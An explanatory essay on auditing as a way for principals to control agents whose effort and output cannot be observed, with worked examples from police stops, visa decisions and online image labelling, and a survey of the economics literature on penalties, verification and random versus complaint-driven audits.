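# Auditing as a way to control agents whose effort and output cannot be observed

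## What is the problem when neither effort nor output can be seen?

Auditing is a way to control someone who does a job on another's behalf when the other party can neither watch the work nor measure its results. That party investigates some of the cases and rewards or punishes according to what it finds. The problem arises in ordinary police work. Suppose an officer stops a man late at night, listens to his story and lets him go. Her sergeant reads in the log that there was a stop and no arrest. He cannot tell from the log whether she checked the story or let the man go because her shift was nearly over, or whether the man had done something that called for an arrest. If the man had, he is unlikely to report the mistake himself. Chicago Booth's *From 2005* (2005) makes this point, which applies equally to an unqualified immigrant whom an official has let in by error.

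Economists call the two sides of such a relationship the principal and the agent. The principal delegates a task and wants it done well. In this case the principal is the police department, with the sergeant acting for it. The agent, which can be a person, an organisation or an AI system, does the task and may have other aims. Effort is the care that the agent puts into a case, which is a burden to the agent. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warned against taking the word too literally, since the same model covers a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive answering to a board. Output is the true quality of the result, in this case whether it was right to let the man go. It differs from the decision itself, which anyone can look up.

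Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, gives a simple model of such jobs. Each case calls for one of two decisions, such as arrest or release, and the two are equally likely to be right. The agent forms a view of which is right. Her view is correct with probability q0 if she is careless and with a higher probability q1 if she takes care. Taking care imposes a burden d on her, in time, trouble or unpleasantness. The principal sees only the decision.

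The problem is moral hazard: the agent's actions affect the principal's interests, but the principal cannot see them, so the agent may not do what the principal wanted. Rasmusen (2005) calls this "hidden actions" in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*. These actions occur after the principal has handed over the task, so moral hazard differs from the problem of telling good recruits from bad ones beforehand. On a flat salary, a careful officer earns her wage minus d and a careless one earns the whole wage, so an officer who cares only about pay and comfort skips the checking. Many officers care about more than that, but a department that uses only a flat salary depends entirely on their doing so.

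### Why paying for results needs results

When a principal cannot see an agent's effort, the textbook remedy is to pay for output instead. The classic analysis is Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), in which the principal sees only a payoff that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Pay that rises with the payoff gives the agent a reason to work, but it also makes the agent's income depend on luck, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for that. The best contract balances incentives against risk, and it does worse than a contract on effort would if effort were visible.

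Holmstrom illustrated the loss from unseen effort with a machine repairman. The owner cannot judge the repair but can time how long the machine runs before it breaks down again. If the owner could see effort, the repairman would get a fixed fee for an agreed amount of it. Since the owner sees only running time, the best contract pays a quarter of that fee if the machine fails at once, and more the longer it runs. In the numerical example, the repairman then puts in half the effort he would if the owner could see it, even though the owner measures the result perfectly.

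In his lecture, Holmström argues that the principal should behave like a statistician when setting pay. The agent should get more than the flat wage for results that are likelier under high effort than under low effort, and less for results that are likelier under low effort. The more lopsided the odds, the larger the adjustment. This leads to the informativeness principle, which Holmström credits to his own 1979 paper and to work by Steven Shavell in the same year. Under this principle, an extra piece of information is worth using in a contract only if it adds something about what the agent did. In burglary insurance, for example, suppose good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes once inside. The insurer should then make the customer bear a fixed sum for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss in full, because the size of the loss gives no information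 about the locks.

All of this assumes that somebody can measure the result. Even the most radical version of the remedy, in which the principal rents the whole business to an agent who does not mind risk and keeps the proceeds, depends on that assumption. Nobody can rent a police beat to an officer on those terms, because there are no proceeds to keep and no agreed value for a correct release.

Prendergast notes that police forces do not pay officers per arrest, although arrests are visible, and arithmetic with his model suggests why. Suppose a careful officer judges 90 stops in 100 correctly and a careless one 60, and that half the stops call for an arrest. In 100 stops, the careful officer arrests 45 people who deserve it and 5 who do not. The careless officer arrests 30 who deserve it and 20 who do not. Both make 50 arrests, so the number of arrests is as uninformative about care as the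 size of the loss was about the locks. The totals are equal only because the model makes the two kinds of case equally common. If one stop in five called for an arrest, the careful officer would make 26 arrests and the careless one 44. But an officer paid per arrest would arrest everybody, and one who knew that the target was 26 could reach it by arresting people at random.

### Wilson's four kinds of agency

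In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies into four kinds, by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see the results. Tavich (2017), in *social sector productivity*, applied the scheme to a single organisation, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, and found all four kinds inside it.

| Kind | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the result? | Example from the ministry |
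|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying income support to older people |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Data analysis and policy advice |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people off benefits and towards independence |
| Coping | No | No | Care and protection services (social work) |

Managers of production work can judge staff by either effort or output. In a procedural agency they can insist that staff follow the procedure, and in a craft agency they can leave staff alone and judge them by the result. Managers of a coping agency, where both effort and output are hidden, can do neither with any confidence. Wilson counted police patrol among the coping organisations.

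Wilson's terms can confuse readers who know economics. He calls the work that staff carry out "outputs" and the effects of that work on the world "outcomes". Economists use "output" to mean the result, which is much closer to Wilson's "outcome". Even specialists mix the two up. Hasnain, Manning and Pierskalla borrowed Wilson's typology for *The Promise of Performance Pay*, a review of bonus schemes, but called the results "outputs" and the work the "production process". From here on, "output" means the quality of the result.

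The categories are also less firm than they look in a table, and Wilson himself advised using them "with caution". Tavich classed policy advice as procedural work because a minister can see that the advice arrived, while Hasnain and colleagues classed policy jobs as coping work. Paying pensions is production work, yet it includes preventing fraud, which takes discretion that managers cannot easily observe. Measurement can also move a job from one category to another. Hasnain and colleagues classed teaching as craft work because tests now capture some of what pupils learn. It is therefore useful to ask what it would cost to find out how well someone did a particular task at a particular time.

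Few studies of performance pay cover coping jobs, where neither effort nor output can be observed. In the World Bank's *Performance-related pay in the public sector*, Manning and Hasnain reported that 61% of 153 studies were favourable to performance pay. Among the 110 studies of jobs whose working process is hard to observe, the share was 60%. They called the number of studies of coping jobs trivial, and found none showing that performance pay helped in such jobs outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These tallies date from about 2014 and don't measure the size of the effects. They also include too few studies of coping jobs to show whether bonuses fail there.

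### Three meanings of "unobservable"

"Unobservable" can mean that nobody will ever know, that somebody could pay to find out, or that somebody knows but cannot prove it. How useful auditing is varies greatly among these cases.

No investigation can establish whether an arrest that was not made would have prevented a burglary the following month. The same difficulty affects the broad results of policing. *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993) argues that there are no "real" measures of a police force's overall success, because police behaviour only partly affects how safe a city is. A rise or fall in robberies may therefore not be due to the police. The usual substitutes, such as response times and arrest rates, measure processes that may have no connection with public order. An auditor asked to establish what cannot be known will end up judging something else, most likely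 the paperwork.

Other things can be found out, but at a cost. A detective could call the witness the man named, look at footage from the corner shop and establish within a day or so whether his story was true, but the department cannot spend a day on every stop. Holmstrom combined this meaning with the previous one when he wrote that full observation of actions is usually "either impossible or prohibitively costly", but the difference is crucial for auditing. If the obstacle is cost, the principal can pay to examine a few cases, and if agents cannot tell in advance which ones, they all know they might be examined. In Prendergast's model, the principal chooses the probability of learning the truth about a case, and the cost rises ever more steeply with that probability. The last step towards certainty costs at least as much as a correct decision is worth, so the principal never checks everything.

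This also explains how auditing can work in a coping agency. Wilson was pessimistic about measuring results for a whole city, but he thought measurement had a better chance on a smaller scale, for instance by paying a resident to count the drug dealers and panhandlers on one street at set times. A single decision is smaller still. A competent investigator can often establish whether a particular man's alibi was true, even though it may be impossible to establish whether the police made the city safer.

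The remaining meaning is that effort or output is known but cannot be proved to a third party. Suppose the sergeant rode along that night and saw that the officer did not bother to check. He now knows, but a disciplinary board or a court has only his word against hers. A contract that docks pay for carelessness does little if no outsider can establish that she was careless. Auditing helps insofar as it produces evidence others can examine, such as witness statements, footage or a written finding with reasons. It helps less when only an experienced colleague would recognise the fault, since the file may then fail to convince anyone outside the trade.

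### Audits, complaints and the other tools

An audit is a costly investigation of one case that reveals whether the agent handled it correctly. The auditor may make mistakes, though Prendergast assumed an infallible one for simplicity. The audit reveals output, from which the principal can only infer effort. With the figures used above, a careful officer still gets 10 stops in 100 wrong, so even an infallible auditor will sometimes find an error that she did her best to avoid. A careless officer gets 40 wrong. If care and carelessness are equally common, an error found by an audit is therefore four times as likely to come from carelessness, which is evidence about effort that the number of arrests could not provide. In Holmstrom's model, any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can leave both principal and agent better off. But the model takes that information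 as given, and an audit has to be paid for. Whether it is worth the cost depends on how often the principal must audit and how heavy the penalty for a discovered error can be.

A complaint is a report that a decision was wrong, made by someone the decision affected. Complaints are useful because this person often already knows the truth and tells the principal where to look. According to Prendergast, investigations of officials are seldom random and typically follow some sign of a mistake, most often a complaint. But complaints reveal only some errors, as the silent suspect on the night patrol shows, and an official who fears them may start giving people whatever they ask for.

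Principals have other tools besides investigation. They can require visible steps, such as a form for every stop, although an officer can complete the form and still decide badly. They can recruit people who would take care without supervision. They can also rely on professional norms. Law & Liberty's *Bureaucracy and Some Bureaucracy Problems* recounts Wilson's view that officials act largely out of camaraderie, professional respect, the norms of their agency and a wish to stay out of trouble. But Wilson also thought that policing lacks clear standards enforced by knowledgeable peers. Finally, principals can trust the judgement of supervisors who spend their days close to the work. Wilson called this habit "soaking and poking" and expected only a minority of police chiefs to take it up.

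## How often must a principal audit, and how hard must it punish?

The officer on night patrol weighs the trouble of checking a story against the punishment she risks by not checking it. Suppose she would want 30 in money per case to put up with the trouble of being careful. As before, she judges 90 stops in 100 correctly if she is careful and 60 if she is careless. Auditors investigate one stop in ten, chosen at random, so the audit rate r, the probability that they investigate a given case, is 0.1. Whenever they find that she decided wrongly, she loses an amount D, the penalty, which might be a fine, a lost promotion or the loss of her job.

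If the auditors never make mistakes, a careless officer loses D in 4 cases out of 100, because she gets 40 wrong and the auditors look at a tenth of those. A careful officer loses it in 1 case out of 100. Care therefore saves her 0.03D per case on average and costs her 30, so it pays if D is at least 1,000. In symbols, the expected penalty is r(1 − q0)D without care and r(1 − q1)D with it. Care pays when the difference covers its cost:

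r(q1 − q0)D ≥ d

This is the effort condition. The left-hand side is a product, so the principal can offset a low value of one factor by raising another. For example, if care raised the officer's accuracy only from 60% to 70%, the penalty would have to be 3,000. Judging people by their results is therefore hardest in jobs where care affects the results least.

Only the gap in payoff between a good and a bad audit result matters for effort, so a bonus would work as well as a penalty, but it would cost the department more. Suppose the department pays 1,000 for each audited decision that turns out to be right. A careful officer then earns 90 per case on average and a careless one 60, which is the same gap of 30. But the department is paying 90 for care that the officer would provide for 30. With a penalty, she needs only 40 per case on top of whatever else keeps her in the job: 30 for the care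 and 10 for the penalties she will still incur on average, since she gets one case in ten wrong even when careful. If the penalty is a fine, the department gets that 10 back.

### Auditors who make mistakes

Real auditors miss some errors and condemn some correct decisions. Let the detection rate s be the probability that an audit condemns a wrongly handled case, and the false alarm rate f the probability that it condemns a correctly handled one. Take s = 0.8 and f = 0.1. In 100 audits of a careful officer's work, the auditors see 10 wrong decisions and condemn 8 of them. They also see 90 correct decisions and condemn 9 of those, which makes 17 in all. In 100 audits of careless work they condemn 32 of the 40 wrong decisions and 6 of the 60 correct ones, or 38. Care now reduces the number of condemnations by 21 per 100 audits instead of 30, and the effort condition becomes:

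r(q1 − q0)(s − f)D ≥ d

The penalty has to rise to about 1,429. If s and f were equal, auditors would condemn good and bad work equally often, and no penalty would make the agent take care.

The auditors' mistakes also raise the careful officer's expected loss. At the smallest penalty that works, she expects to lose 10 per case with perfect auditors (0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000) and about 24 with these auditors (0.1 × 0.17 × 1,429). More than half of her penalties, 9 out of 17, are for correct decisions. Her pay has to cover the expected loss as well as the 30 for her effort, or she will look for another job.

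Missed errors and false alarms weaken incentives equally, since only the difference s − f enters the condition, but their costs differ. If the auditors caught only 70% of errors and never condemned a correct decision, the difference would still be 0.7 and the penalty still 1,429, but the careful officer's expected loss would fall back to 10. When most decisions are right, a principal with money to improve auditing should usually spend it on reducing false alarms first.

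The calculation assumes that the officer regards a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10. It also assumes that she cares about losing D and cannot guess which cases the auditors will choose. If the agent is an AI system, it may not care about losing D. The calculation would also change if the principal chose which cases to audit based on signs of trouble.

### Rare audits and enormous penalties

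Only the product of the audit rate r and the penalty D matters for the effort condition. With perfect auditors, any combination in which r times D equals 100 satisfies it. Audits cost money and threats cost little, so the principal has a reason to audit very little and punish very hard. In the table, each audit costs 500, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Audit rate | Penalty needed with perfect audits | Penalty needed if s = 0.8 and f = 0.1 | Audit cost per case |
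|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 14,286 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 142,857 | 0.50 |

If the department audits one case in ten, it spends more on audits than the care costs. Care and audits together cost 80 per case and produce 0.3 extra correct decisions, so they are worth having only if a correct decision is worth at least about 267. If the department audits one case in a hundred, that minimum falls to about 117.

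Becker (1974) makes the argument for moving down the table in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker compared the harm that crime does with the costs of catching and punishing offenders. Suppose the state halves the probability of conviction and doubles the punishment. An offender who is neutral towards risk faces the same expected punishment and commits the same number of offences, while the state spends less on police and courts. The state can keep doing this, so the cheapest policy is a probability of conviction close to zero with a correspondingly severe punishment. If offenders dislike risk, the case is even stronger, because a small chance of a severe punishment deters them more than its expected value would suggest. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summed the policy up as "hang offenders with probability zero", a phrase that Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011)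 quote in their review of the literature in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*. They also apply the argument to a principal who monitors an agent.

Becker did not think the argument described actual criminals. Estimates for seven felonies in American states suggested that offences responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. He inferred that offenders like risk, at least in that range. If the expected punishment stays the same, making punishment rarer and harsher deters such people less, so the best policy combines a moderate probability with a moderate punishment.

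Few employers follow the extreme policy either. Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, note that firms devote considerable resources to monitoring their staff and cannot or will not punish them hard enough to eliminate misbehaviour. Becker's model departs from practice mostly because it assumes that penalties can grow without limit at no cost. People also do not weigh small probabilities the way his calculation requires, but Dhami and al-Nowaihi reached the same conclusion as Becker using two theories that fit the evidence on risky choices better, one of which also allows for people who feel losses more keenly than gains.

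One obstacle to heavy fines is the agent's limited wealth. If an officer's only wealth is 20,000 in savings, raising the fine from 20,000 to 100,000 does not deter her further, because she cannot pay more than she has.

Wrongful punishment is another objection to very large fines. In the bottom row of the table, a careful officer who handles 100 cases a year has roughly a 1.7% chance each year of a ruinous fine of 142,857, and the decision she is fined for was more likely than not correct. Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite several papers in which the danger of convicting innocent people makes very large fines undesirable.

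Risk aversion makes a given threat more effective, as Becker noted, so the penalty could be somewhat lower than in the table. But it also makes a careful officer want extra pay, because even perfect auditors will sometimes catch her in an honest error. The department recovers little of that pay, since it almost never collects a fine. If the principal cares about the agent's welfare, as a government should, the harm to the few agents ruined by fines also counts against heavy penalties.

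Some penalties are so severe that nobody will impose them. Becker remarked that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict, and later writers added that a society's sense of fairness may rule out the severity his argument calls for. Suppose that the officer's job is worth 50,000 more to her than the next best one. In theory, the threat of dismissal lets the department audit only one case in 500. But the officer would then have to lose her job over a single wrong decision, and even careful officers make a wrong decision in one stop out of ten. If a disciplinary board dismisses only one in fifty of the officers whom the auditors catch, the expected penalty falls to 1,000, and the department has to go back to auditing one case in ten. George Stigler objected in 1970 that very heavy penalties also leave no room for heavier ones. If an officer already loses everything for a minor lapse, she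 has no reason to stop short of a major one.

### A cap on the penalty is a floor under auditing

All these obstacles put a ceiling on D. Call it Dmax and rearrange the effort condition:

r ≥ d / [(q1 − q0)(s − f)Dmax]

If the maximum penalty the department can impose is 500, it must audit at least 20% of stops with perfect auditors and about 29% with fallible ones. If the maximum is less than 100, or less than 143 with fallible auditors, an officer would rather be careless even if the department audited every stop.

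A principal can increase the maximum punishment by paying an efficiency wage, meaning one well above the going rate. The agent then loses more if dismissed, so the principal can audit less. Bohren and Kravitz describe a more general version, in which the firm does not threaten a worker with a fine she cannot pay, but gives her the same sum at the start and takes it back if it finds evidence of shirking. Her incentives are unchanged, but the firm's wage bill rises by that sum, and at some point hiring her is no longer worthwhile. When choosing how often to audit, the principal therefore has to weigh spending on auditors against spending on wages.

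### Verifying what the agent reports

Much of the theory of auditing developed around a related problem, in which the agent has private information and the principal wants the agent to report it truthfully. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm that raises money for a project whose return only the firm can see. The investor can verify the return without error, but doing so uses resources. The contract must specify in advance when the investor will verify the return and how much the firm pays in each case.

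If the firm could pay 30 after reporting one return and 50 after reporting another, with neither report verified, it would always report the return that went with 30. So the payment must be the same for all reports that the investor does not verify. The firm must also gain by admitting to a bad year, so the payment after verification, plus the cost of verification, must be below that fixed amount. Townsend showed that under certain conditions, the best contract has the investor verify all returns below some threshold and none above it. Ordinary debt works this way. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and if it cannot pay, a costly bankruptcy process establishes what it has. The same reasoning yields an insurance policy with a deductible, where the customer absorbs small losses and the insurer inspects only large ones.

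In this contract the investor verifies every low report, which Townsend showed is wasteful. Suppose a project has only two possible returns. A firm that earns the high return but reports the low one is certain to be caught and can lose everything, so it strongly prefers to report honestly. The investor can therefore lower the probability of verification somewhat below 1 without tempting the firm to lie, and save part of the cost. Townsend acknowledged that this result weakens his case for the simple contract.

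Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out what the random version looks like. Their principal might be a tax collector, or the brigands in a Kurosawa film who demand tribute from a village. It does not know how much any particular person owns, but it can commit itself in advance to an audit rate for each report. Nobody can pay more than they have. One of their examples has three levels of wealth and audits that cost 1 each:

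| Wealth | Share of people | Payment if there is no audit | Audit rate | Payment if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One half | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | One quarter | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | One quarter | 2.2 | 0 | Does not arise |

A liar who is audited loses everything. Someone with wealth 3 keeps 0.8 by telling the truth. Claiming to have 2 gives him an 80% chance of keeping 1, and claiming to have 1 gives him a 40% chance of keeping 2. Both lies are worth 0.8 on average, so he gains nothing by lying. The collector audits low reports more often because those are the reports a liar would make, and it never audits the highest report because nobody gains by claiming to be richer than they are.

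The oddest entry in the table is the zero, which is what a person with wealth 2 pays if he reports it honestly and is audited. If he is not audited, he pays 2. The collector wants an average of 1.6 from such people and could also get it by, for instance, charging 1.6 whether or not it audits. But a richer person who pretends to have 2 makes the payment only when he is not audited, because an audit costs him everything. A higher payment without an audit therefore makes lying less attractive, and the rebate that keeps the average at 1.6 goes only to honest people. With rebates, the collector nets 1.1 per person in the example. If it could not stop itself from keeping everything after each audit, it could net at most 1.0.

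Border and Sobel had to limit rewards as well as penalties. Otherwise the collector could promise honest people a vast reward if audited and then hardly ever audit, which is Becker's policy with a huge reward in place of the huge penalty. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, reached similar conclusions for taxpayers and insurance customers who dislike risk: the principal should audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true. In both analyses the principal carries out the audits and pays the rewards it promised, although once the honest reports are in it would rather save the cost of both.

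Random audits lose much of their appeal when auditors make mistakes. Duncan and Nolan (2017), in *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, kept Townsend's risk-averse borrower but assumed that audits can be wrong. Random audits need large penalties to keep borrowers honest, so an honest borrower in a bad year fears that an auditor will wrongly contradict her when a penalty would hurt her most. Auditing more often lets the lender reduce the penalty. In the worst years it is worth raising the audit rate all the way to 100%, while in better years the lender does not audit at all. In many such cases, the best arrangement is therefore to audit every bad year and keep penalties moderate, which is the reverse of Becker's advice.

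### What changes when effort is hidden

In all four analyses, the borrower or taxpayer knows the truth, and the only question is whether she will report it. An officer who did not check the man's story doesn't know whether it is true, so he has no truth to hide. Townsend similarly distinguished his own work from models in which the result depends on what the agent does.

The difference matters most for penalties. An honest taxpayer never fails an accurate audit, so the collector never has to impose the penalty for lying and can make it as large as people's wealth allows without harming anyone honest. A careful officer fails one audit in ten even if the auditors make no mistakes, so the penalties fall partly on officers the department wants to keep. That is why her pay had to include the extra 10. The collector can also use taxpayers' reports to decide whom to audit, whereas the department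 can't use its log this way because careless and careful releases look the same in it.

Rewards carry over more easily, because a bonus for each audited decision that was right gives the officer a reason to take care. But a careful officer can still miss the bonus through bad luck, which never happens to a taxpayer.

Auditing works better if the auditors can establish effort itself, for instance from telephone records that show whether the officer rang the witness. A careful officer would then always pass and a careless one would always fail. The effort condition would become rD ≥ d, the penalty would fall from 1,000 to 300, and the careful officer would expect to lose nothing. But the evidence must be hard to produce without taking care, and an officer can ring the witness and ignore the answer.

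### Workers who check one another

Sometimes the principal has no auditor who can find the right answer more cheaply than the agent. Bohren and Kravitz studied one such case, a firm that hires people online to decide whether images on an auction site are obscene. Looking at an image costs a worker 2 cents' worth of time and reveals the answer for certain. Only 5% of images are obscene, so a worker who approves everything without looking is right 95% of the time. The firm's only way to check an answer is to give the same image to a second worker and see whether they agree.

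If the firm could fine workers, it would follow Becker's recommendation by duplicating very few images and fining heavily for any disagreement. The work would then cost little more than 2 cents an image. But online workers can leave rather than pay a fine, so the firm can only withhold their pay. If two workers are given the same image and each gets a wage w when their answers match, a worker who looks earns w minus 2 cents, while one who guesses expects 0.95w. Looking is worthwhile only if w is at least 40 cents, so the firm pays 80 cents in total for an image that takes 2 cents of work.

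Bundling brings the price down. The firm gives each worker ten images and pays for the whole batch only if every answer that it checks matches. A worker who guesses on all ten now has only a 60% chance of matching throughout if the firm checks them all. For a bundle of any size, Bohren and Kravitz derived the wage per image that makes looking worthwhile:

w = c / (1 − [(1 − k + 2kπ) / (1 + k)]^J)

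Here c is the cost of looking, π the probability of the more common answer, J the number of images in the bundle and k the probability that the firm gives an image to a second worker. The expression in square brackets is the probability that a guess on one image goes undetected. Raising k lowers the wage w but means paying more workers, so the firm chooses the k that minimizes (1 + k)w. With ten images, this k is about 0.8, the wage is about 5.5 cents, and each image costs the firm just under 10 cents. As bundles grow, the necessary checking rate falls towards zero.

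The firm raises D in the effort condition without fining anyone, because a worker who makes a mistake on one image now loses her pay for ten. Any principal whose agent handles many cases can do the same, but the method also punishes honest errors. The model assumes that workers who look are never wrong. If careful workers were right only 90% of the time, like the police officer, and their errors were independent, two of them would agree on 82% of cases. All ten answers in a bundle would match only about 14% of the time, so most careful workers would go unpaid.

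The calculation also assumes that the other worker actually looks. If all the workers approve everything without looking, their answers match and they all get paid. Comparing workers' answers rewards agreement, which is evidence of care only if they have no easier way to agree.

### Verification, a lighter workload and dismissal

Most agents stay in a job for years and stand to lose the remaining years if they are dismissed. In *Trust with Evidence*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) modelled a visa officer who has to study each application to find out whether the applicant qualifies. She dislikes the work and may prefer one decision, such as approval, whatever the facts. Her wage is fixed. The immigration authority can verify a case, at a cost, to learn whether she established the facts and what they were. It can also lighten her workload or dismiss her.

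If she has no bias, the best policy satisfies

vδu = c

where v is the probability of verification, u is the value to her of continuing in the job after she passes, δ discounts that value because it lies in the future, and c is the cost of effort. This is the effort condition again, with the audit rate v and the penalty δu, in the simpler form that applies when an audit reveals effort. If care costs 30 and her discounted future in the job is worth 300, the authority must verify one case in ten.

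The authority can verify less if it makes that future more attractive. If a promise of easier work later raises its value to 400, the rate drops to 7.5%. Ahmadzadeh showed that some such promise is always worthwhile, even when verification is cheap and careless decisions do great harm. If the authority lets the officer ease off after she has passed a certain number of verifications, her job becomes more valuable to her at every earlier stage. The authority can then verify less throughout, while her slackness harms it only once and late. He calls this accumulation of savings "snowballing". The cheaper verification is, the longer she should have to wait, and the net gain shrinks towards zero as the wait grows, so an authority with cheap audits would lose little by making no such promise.

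How much the authority can promise the officer depends on whether it can commit to keeping the promise. If it can, the best policy always includes some chance that she eventually stops working but keeps her wage. If it cannot, it can promise only to reduce her work, not to end it, because she knows it would rather dismiss an idle officer than pay her.

An officer who is biased toward approving applications must face a stronger threat of audit after an approval than after a refusal. While trust is low, the authority may need to verify both, because the officer might otherwise skip the work and refuse everyone. As she passes verifications, her job becomes more valuable to her and she is less tempted to do this, so the authority can concentrate on approvals.

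If the agent's bias is strong, even this is not enough, so the authority also uses her record of unverified decisions. Each unverified approval lowers her standing and each unverified refusal raises it. When the benefit she expects from her bias exceeds the cost of effort, she will eventually lose her job after a run of unverified approvals, even if all of them were correct. The authority gains nothing from the dismissal itself, but the prospect of it lowers verification costs in the years before.

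In Ahmadzadeh's model, an officer who does the work always learns the truth, and verification always confirms it. Dismissal for a single failed verification therefore never harms an officer who complies. With the error rates used above, however, auditors would fail 17 of every 100 cases they checked from a careful officer. If they audited one case in ten and a single failure meant dismissal, she could expect to last about 59 cases.

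## Which cases should be audited?

The police department picked stops to audit at random because nothing in its log separated careless decisions from careful ones. Many principals have more information. They may know of signs that often accompany errors, such as a missing document, or hear from people who think a decision was wrong. A principal that uses this information can find many more errors with the same number of audits, but its auditors may then miss some kinds of error altogether.

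Suppose a visa office makes 10,000 decisions a year, half grants and half refusals. Its officers wrongly refuse 200 applicants and wrongly admit another 200, so 4% of decisions are wrong. Of the 200 people wrongly refused, 150 complain, as do 50 people who were rightly refused. The office can audit 200 decisions, and its auditors make no mistakes.

Auditing cases at random finds about 8 errors. Auditing complaints finds 150, but no wrongful grants, because people who receive a visa don't complain. Using a risk signal gives a result between these two. Suppose one file in ten lacks a document, and those 1,000 files contain half of the errors of each kind. Then one in five of those files is wrong, and 200 audits among them find 40 errors.

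| How the office picks 200 cases | Wrongful refusals found | Wrongful grants found | Chance of auditing a given wrongful grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 4 | 2% |
| At random among files with a missing document | 20 | 20 | 20% if a document is missing, otherwise 0 |
| By complaint | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters for incentives because no penalty can make an officer take care to avoid wrongful grants if they are never audited. Risk signals have a similar weakness, since an officer who knows that missing documents attract auditors can collect the documents and skip the other checks.

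Choosing cases well also reduces the number of correct decisions that fallible auditors condemn. Suppose auditors catch 80% of errors and condemn 10% of correct decisions. In 200 random cases, they condemn about 26 decisions, of which about 19 were correct. In the 200 complaint cases, they condemn 125, of which 5 were correct.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists call two of these methods "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight, terms introduced by McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In police patrol oversight, the US Congress examines a sample of what government agencies do and looks for violations. In fire alarm oversight, it sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to report violations, and waits for their reports. McCubbins and Schwartz were answering critics who thought Congress had neglected its duty because it did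 so little patrolling. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, summarised their argument that a lack of visible monitoring does not show a lack of control, since the prospect of an alarm can itself make an agency comply.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. A legislator on patrol spends most of her time on decisions that harmed nobody, which earns her no credit from voters. Her sample is small, so she misses most of the violations her supporters care about, much as random audits of the visa office miss 392 errors out of 400. With alarms, other people do much of the work by watching the agency and bringing complaints. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, add that direct monitoring defeats one of the main purposes of delegating, which is to leave specialised work to specialists.

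*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023), an exploratory analysis, suggests that Congress oversees the executive branch far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Congress may have seemed to mostly wait partly because scholars defined oversight too narrowly.

An alarm sounds only if a decision harms someone who knows about it and is able to complain. A wrongful grant usually doesn't set one off, because any harm is spread thinly over the public. The 50 wrongly refused applicants who stay silent may not know they qualified, or may have no one to help them complain. Some agencies also have fewer organised groups watching them. Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies often lack the scrutiny from civil society that commentators praise at the federal level, and are on the whole less transparent. A legislature that relies on alarms may therefore receive no complaints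 about a badly run agency and conclude that it is performing well.

Alarms can also be false. Lupia and McCubbins point out that anyone who can report on an agency can also mislead the legislature. The legislature can learn from a report only if it knows something about the motives of the person who made it. According to Bawn, there are grounds for believing a report if it took substantial effort or money to make, if the person making it would suffer for lying, or if that person is known to want the same thing as the legislature. An established industry group often has the expertise to judge an agency's proposal and a reputation to protect. Unorganised consumers have to spend effort finding out what the proposal would do, and have no reputation at stake. Bawn also expects the groups that win or lose from regulation to hold more extreme preferences than either Congress or the agency.

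A source that complains too readily loses its value. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe how this can happen in American courts. When a panel of three appeal judges departs from the Supreme Court's doctrine, a dissent by one of them can alert the Court. But a judge with extreme views may dissent over small departures that the Court would rather let pass, and the Court may start to ignore her.

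In the visa office, complaints are useful for choosing which refusals to audit because 75% of wrongly refused applicants complain and only about 1% of rightly refused ones do. If all 5,000 refused applicants complained, 200 audits drawn from their complaints would find about 8 errors, no more than random selection would. A fee for complaining would discourage hopeless complaints, but also poor applicants with valid ones.

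### What only random audits can measure

Suppose complaints to the visa office rise by half in a year. Its officers may have become careless, or a charity may have started helping applicants to complain. Auditing the complaints cannot show which happened, because it covers only the people who complained. The 150 justified complaints show that at least 1.5% of decisions were wrong, but the true rate could be 20%.

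Random audits cover everyone. Eight errors in 200 random cases give an estimate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 8%. That is imprecise, but it includes the wrongful grants and the applicants who stayed silent. The office can correct the estimate for its auditors' mistakes if it knows their detection rate s and false alarm rate f:

true error rate = (share of audited cases condemned − f) / (s − f)

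The fallible auditors above condemn 12.8% of randomly chosen cases, and (0.128 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) recovers the true rate of 4%. This correction does not work when complaints determine which cases are audited, because those cases are not typical of the rest.

The office can combine methods. If it audits 100 complaints and 100 randomly chosen grants, it finds about 75 wrongful refusals and 4 wrongful grants, and every officer knows that a careless grant might be audited. Random audits also show whether a risk signal still predicts errors. An office that audits only files with missing documents won't find out if its officers start making most of their errors in complete files.

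When random audits find no errors, the error rate may still be well above zero. According to the rule of three, if n random cases contain no errors, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is p, the probability that n cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a higher error rate would rarely produce a sample with no errors. For the visa office, 200 audits without an error would only mean that the error rate is probably below 1.5%, which still allows up to about 150 wrong decisions a year.

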